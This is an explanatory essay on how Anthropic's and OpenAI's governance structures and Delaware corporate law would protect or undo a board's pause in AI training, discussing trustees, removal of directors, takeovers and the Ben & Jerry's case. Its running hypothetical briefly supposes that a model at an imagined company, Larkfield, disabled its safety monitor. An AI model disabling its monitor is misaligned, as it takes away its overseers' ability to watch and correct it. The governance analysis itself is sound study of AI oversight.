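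But the power to overrule the Trust has moved from investors to the founders, whose votes protect a pause if investors are the main threat to it. The founders have promised to give away most of their stock, so a pause would cost them less than it would cost an ordinary investor. They also started the company because they worried about AI, and Dario Amodei announced the November delay.

They are less help when the founders themselves want to continue. Several of the founders run the company, and the Trust's directors are supposed to supervise them. If those directors wanted to replace the chief executive because he refused to halt a dangerous training run, he and his co-founders could ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust. The employees' vote would then be the main protection left, and employees might well side with the people who lead them.

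Stein-Perlman's point about evidence still applies. The Trust has appointed well-known directors, but it has never publicly used its power against the wishes of the founders or investors. They and the trustees may have agreed so far, or the trustees may avoid fights they might lose. Kolter testified that his committee had delayed models at OpenAI, but nobody has given similar public evidence about the Trust.

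The balance will shift again as the founders leave. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Class A holders would then have the whole general vote and elect three directors, while the Trust, whose share has no expiry date, would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, though this could take decades to happen. Dina reports that each founder may name a confidential, ranked list of successors, so investors may not know in advance who will help cast the deciding vote.

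## Whether the power to replace directors undoes their protection

OpenAI Group's charter frees its directors from "any liability whatsoever" for putting the mission first in safety decisions, as Fried and Reiter (2026) report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. The charter does not protect them from removal, however. If they halted a model, the OpenAI Foundation could replace all of them, and the new directors could release it that same day.

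A director who loses her seat does not become liable for what she did while she held it. Under Section 102(b)(7), repealing an exculpation clause normally leaves earlier decisions covered. Section 145(f) stops a company from canceling a former director's right to have her legal expenses paid, unless the original terms allowed this. A Larkfield director who voted for the halt could therefore be replaced without having to pay damages or legal expenses from her own savings.

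The halt itself could end much sooner, because new directors can vote to restart the run. If they are informed and disinterested, Section 365(b) protects them as fully as it protected the old board.

### Who must agree to each change

People who want to end a pause can try to replace the directors, change the rules the directors work under, or buy the company. The table shows whose agreement they would need under Delaware's default rules and the known terms of each company's charter. A charter can require more than the default rules do.

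| Route | Anthropic | OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|
| Electing new directors | The Trust for four seats, the founders for three | The Foundation |
| Amending the charter | The board and the founders, plus the Trust if its share would lose rights | The board and stockholders, plus the Foundation for terms that protect it or the mission |
| Leaving PBC status | The board and the founders | The board, stockholders and the Foundation |
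| Merging with a buyer | The board and the founders | The board, stockholders and the Foundation |
| Moving to another state | The board and the founders | The board and stockholders, plus the Foundation if its rights or the mission would change |

At most Delaware companies, a majority of the votes is enough to remove the whole board at any time, without giving a reason. Investors who disliked a pause in AI development could therefore replace the directors and end it within weeks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's investors can't do this. OpenAI's can remove some directors, but Fried and Reiter think the power has "little bite", partly because the Foundation fills the empty seats. The Foundation also keeps a majority of the votes for directors as long as it owns one share of its special stock, so it could sell nearly all its other shares to pay for its charitable work and still choose the board.

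A charter amendment could take the decision to halt development away from the directors without replacing them, for example by requiring a stockholder vote for any halt longer than 30 days. At Anthropic, the founders have the votes to pass such an amendment, but the board must propose it first, and the Trust's four directors can refuse.

If the designated director sided with the founders' three directors, however, the board could propose the amendment, and the trustees might not get a separate vote. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a class of stock votes separately only when an amendment harms rights that only that class has. The Trust's special right is to elect directors, and a 30-day limit on halts would not change that right.

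### Leaving PBC status

A company stops being a PBC by deleting the public benefit provisions from its charter. Since 2020, this has required a board proposal and a simple majority of the votes, like any other charter amendment.

At Anthropic, four directors and the founders could therefore do it, unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. It is unclear whether the Trust could object. Fried and Reiter, writing before the listing, say in one place that the trustees have only a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions, and in another that they can veto changes to the public benefit. At OpenAI, the Foundation clearly has such a veto.

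If Anthropic gave up its PBC status, the Trust would still elect four of its directors, and they could still vote to keep a training run halted. But they would then owe the duties of an ordinary board, so they would need a financial reason for the halt.

Replacing the directors would also take time, and a six-week delay could be nearly over by the time they were replaced. A listed company must hold a stockholder meeting or, if its charter lets a majority act in writing, send the other stockholders an explanation at least 20 days before the change takes effect.

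### Mergers and moves to another state

A merger needs the approval of the board and a majority of the votes. It is more dangerous to the Trust than an amendment, because a class of stock whose rights disappear in a merger does not automatically get a separate vote. Delaware courts look for charter language that clearly covers mergers, as they did in *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998). Fried and Reiter found provisions in Anthropic's earlier charter meant to protect the Trust's right to appoint directors, but how well they would protect it in a merger depends on their exact wording.

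Moving to another state takes the same two approvals. Until 2022, a company converting directly into another state's corporation needed every stockholder to agree, but a majority is now enough. Courts are also unlikely to block the move. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's plan to move to Nevada, although stockholders complained that Nevada law would make its directors harder to sue.

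If a company left Delaware, Section 365 and the only court opinion on its safe harbor would no longer apply to its directors. Nevada and Texas have their own versions of the public benefit form, so the company could keep a stated benefit, but its directors would be under a different statute, which might protect them more or less than Delaware's does. The move would not replace any directors, so it is a slow and uncertain way to end a pause.

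OpenAI would gain little from reincorporating outside Delaware. The Foundation is a Delaware nonprofit, and the agreement with California's attorney general would remain in force wherever OpenAI Group was incorporated.

### A high bid from a buyer who would restart

A takeover bid would put much more pressure on a board than a meeting of angry stockholders. Suppose Larkfield's shares trade at $83, the price at which Anthropic sold its own. A larger rival offers $110 in its own stock for each share and says it will restart the halted run within a week. If Larkfield has about 18 billion shares, as Anthropic does, stockholders would gain roughly $486 billion by selling, which is 24 times the estimated cost of the pause.

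Even an ordinary board may turn down a high bid, but it needs a financial reason. In *Airgas* (2011), Chancellor Chandler, who had ruled against craigslist's poison pill a few months earlier, let the gas supplier Airgas keep its pill against an offer of $70 a share because its directors believed in good faith that the company was worth at least $78 a share.

Larkfield's directors could refuse an offer of $110 a share even if they thought their own plan would never make the shares worth that much. On Cook's reasoning, they may weigh what the buyer would do with the model against the price.

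The directors would still have to get the offer valued and ask the bidder exactly what it would do with the model. If the bidder agreed to complete the six-month investigation first, the board would lose its main argument for refusing. If the board adopted a poison pill, a judge might apply enhanced scrutiny. MPower's committee had accepted a deal, so Cook did not have to decide how the safe harbor applies to directors who turn one down.

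The bidder could also go around the board and offer to buy shares directly from investors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales to explain why many would sell even if they wanted the pause to continue. An investor with a few hundred shares knows that her decision will not affect the outcome, so she does not feel responsible for it and takes the money. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder wins control of a company whose owners would have preferred to refuse. Hart and Zingales expect boards to anticipate this and drop costly principles before a bidder appears.

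Anthropic's founders can't reason like that, because their decision would determine the outcome. According to Anthropic's filing, the nonvoting stock held by Amazon, Google and other partners generally becomes voting stock when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, so a bidder could also gain votes by buying that stock. But even a bidder who bought every share except the founders' would have only about 45% of the general vote. If the founders agreed to sell, the bidder would still need the board to approve a merger, and the Trust's directors could refuse.

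A bidder for OpenAI Group would have to persuade the Foundation, which can veto a merger or a sale of important assets. In February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's control of the business, and the nonprofit's board unanimously rejected the offer.

### The argument against directors nobody can remove

Both companies have made it hard for investors to remove the people who protect the mission. Fried and Reiter, of Harvard Law School, argued in May 2026 that this can go badly wrong. They use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Critics usually complain that guardians will give in to commercial pressure and do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much.

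A board that pursues profit can measure its success, and investors can tie its pay to the share price. Nobody can write a similar contract that rewards directors for benefiting humanity. Guardians therefore have no financial incentive to pursue the mission well, and investors cannot replace them if they pursue it badly. They may hurt both investors and the mission, which the paper calls "double trouble".

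Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians had a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They exclude Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors, and The Hershey Company, because the trust that controls it exists to fund a school and so has as much interest in profits as any investor.

### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

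Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To get the deal, it agreed to an unusual board of 11 directors. Unilever appointed two. The other nine chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. The board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations.

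For about 20 years, the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. By the board's account, it objected in 2008 to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept the factory open.

On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. Unilever had opposed the decision. The chief executive Unilever had appointed added a sentence to the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement, and Ben & Jerry's board publicly objected to the addition.

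Over 30 American states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. The company's market value, then about $150 billion, quickly fell by almost $10 billion. The activist investor Nelson Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and its chief executive announced his retirement two months later.

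The licensee also sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the rights to sell Ben & Jerry's under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked. The directors' effort to end those sales had led to this settlement, and they sued Unilever the next month and again in November 2024.

Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum then changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years of service. The new limit removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two colleagues. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the two company appointees on the board. The former directors are challenging these changes in court. If Magnum wins, directors whom nobody outside their own group could remove will have lost their seats through a bylaw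 change.

### How strong a warning is it?

The figures do not show how much the boycott cost because, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and these caused part of the $10 billion fall. Fried has also worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The directors did win concessions in a December 2022 settlement, in which Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The two sides later fought over whether Unilever had kept these promises.

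The case could also support the opposite conclusion. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames the structure for exposing the mission to "an unchecked parent corporation". On this view, the directors failed because they had too little power. Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the chief executive, so it could hand the Israeli business to someone else over the directors' protests.

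That reading seems at least as relevant to AI. A majority of Anthropic's board can dismiss the chief executive, and nobody can restart a training run or sell a model against the board's wishes without breaking the company's own rules. Directors with that much power are less likely to face a workaround like Unilever's, but they could do far more damage if they were wrong, which is Fried and Reiter's concern.

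Fried and Reiter's second case is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023, when about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave. Most of the directors lost their seats, and several researchers known for caution later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter conclude that the attempt may have made OpenAI less safe. They admit that the directors may have had reasons other than safety, and the board never got to show what it would have done with a new chief executive.

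### Why removal might help

Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's design because of the "kill switch" that its investors then held over the Trust. Guardians will try not to provoke people who can remove them. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said that guardians in this position can push the company in a certain direction, "but they can't go too far".

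He and Reiter do not expect investors to use their power to replace directors against a well-founded pause. If humanity were really in danger, a supermajority would probably agree with the directors, and those who disagreed might fear public anger or government action. Investors would be most likely to replace directors who were unreasonable. OpenAI's investors have no such remedy, so its guardians could do more harm before anybody stopped them.

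The two also found that the aims of Anthropic's trustees are closer to investors' aims than the OpenAI Foundation's are. The Trust's purposes, like a PBC's, include stockholders' financial interests, but the OpenAI Foundation's mission does not. Anthropic's trustees therefore never have to ignore those interests, even in a decision about safety.

This argument needs revising after Anthropic's listing. Fried and Reiter noticed that founders who cared less about profit could prevent other investors from using the switch, but they expected a listing to dilute the founders' votes. Instead, the founders and employees appear to have gained control of the switch, which leaves Anthropic's outside investors with about as little control as OpenAI's. The trustees still have reason to fear the switch, but now because of the founders and employees rather than the people who bought shares in November.

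### Why removal might deter a pause

The threat of replacement that discourages reckless directors will also discourage cautious ones. Suppose a Larkfield director believes the safety team needs a six-month halt but expects the founders and employees to overrule the Trust after three months. She might vote for a two-month halt to avoid the fight. The board's minutes would record a careful decision to pause for two months, and outsiders would not learn that she had wanted a longer halt.

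Fried and Reiter accept this drawback. They write that the switch makes guardians more likely to do too little and would substantially weaken their ability to protect society. They answer that investors would support a pause if the danger were real, but this argument works best when everyone can see the danger. At Larkfield, nobody knows why the model disabled its monitor. People who stand to lose $20 billion will tend to favor the innocent explanation, and may do so sincerely.

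The possibility of removal could still help a pause last, because directors who know that others can remove them have a reason to explain themselves early and win over the staff. OpenAI's directors might have explained themselves better in 2023 if they had needed the employees' votes.

### The argument that companies drift toward profit

Other scholars think the main pressure on directors comes from people who do not need votes to exert it. Hart and Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how companies gradually give up their social commitments, and they were mainly worried about stockholders and takeovers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, borrows their term but argues that AI companies have defended themselves against stockholders and left themselves open to "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who also own a share of future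 profits.

A board with perfect legal protection and secure seats can still give way to employees or suppliers who could shut the company down by leaving. Employees usually suffer when a company cares only about profit, because it may cut their wages or jobs. Skilled AI researchers have little to fear from such cuts, since a rival would hire them at once, and their stock can make them rich. A supplier such as Microsoft gains from the AI company's growth and also controls the computers it runs on. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

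Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard Law School, argued in a 2023 *Harvard Business Review* article cited by Fried and Reiter that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" because AI companies need so much investment. In 2024 he added that state attorneys general, who enforce the duties of nonprofit directors, are too busy and understaffed to do it properly. That is a fair worry about OpenAI, although the two attorneys general who oversee it have since taken more interest in the company than he might have expected.

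His first point applies to Anthropic even though its investors have few votes. The company's cash, including the money from its listing, would cover only a little over half of the computing costs it expects before the end of 2030. Revenue can cover much of the rest, but a long pause would reduce revenue and could leave the company needing more money from investors, who could refuse to provide it unless training resumed.

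The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests giving employees more stock if the company meets its safety goals and less if it has accidents, so a halt would cost them less. The company could also sell bonds that it would not have to repay if it met those goals, and use the money to pay staff in cash. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that few investors want such bonds, and that stock awards usually depend on about three years of results, while some dangers may take decades to appear. According to the chapter, a body like the Trust would be the most trustworthy judge of whether a company had met its goals.

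### Three companies and one disputed crisis

Both sides rely heavily on what happened at OpenAI in 2023. Fried and Reiter use it to show what happens when guardians go too far, while the *Harvard Law Review* chapter uses it to show that employees and a supplier can defeat a board that no stockholder could remove. Both descriptions fit the known facts, and both suggest that a board should not expect to win against nearly all of its staff.

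Beyond that, the evidence is limited. Fried and Reiter describe only three cases. Two of the arrangements failed, one of them after working tolerably well for two decades. That failure involved a dispute over where to sell ice cream, so it is weak evidence of how investors would respond if directors halted a training run because of alarming test results. The chapter mentions research on companies owned by foundations, which are common in parts of Europe and have been fairly profitable, but few of them have a mission that could require them to stop making their main product.

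Recent events are also mixed. In February 2026, Anthropic cited competition when it weakened its promise to pause, which fits the drift argument. In the second half of the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed work even though this put them at some disadvantage, and no director is known to have lost a seat over it. But those delays were short, and the chief executives supported them. A director who voted for a long halt against the wishes of the chief executive, the staff and the main suppliers would be in a much weaker position, and no director has publicly tried this since 2023.
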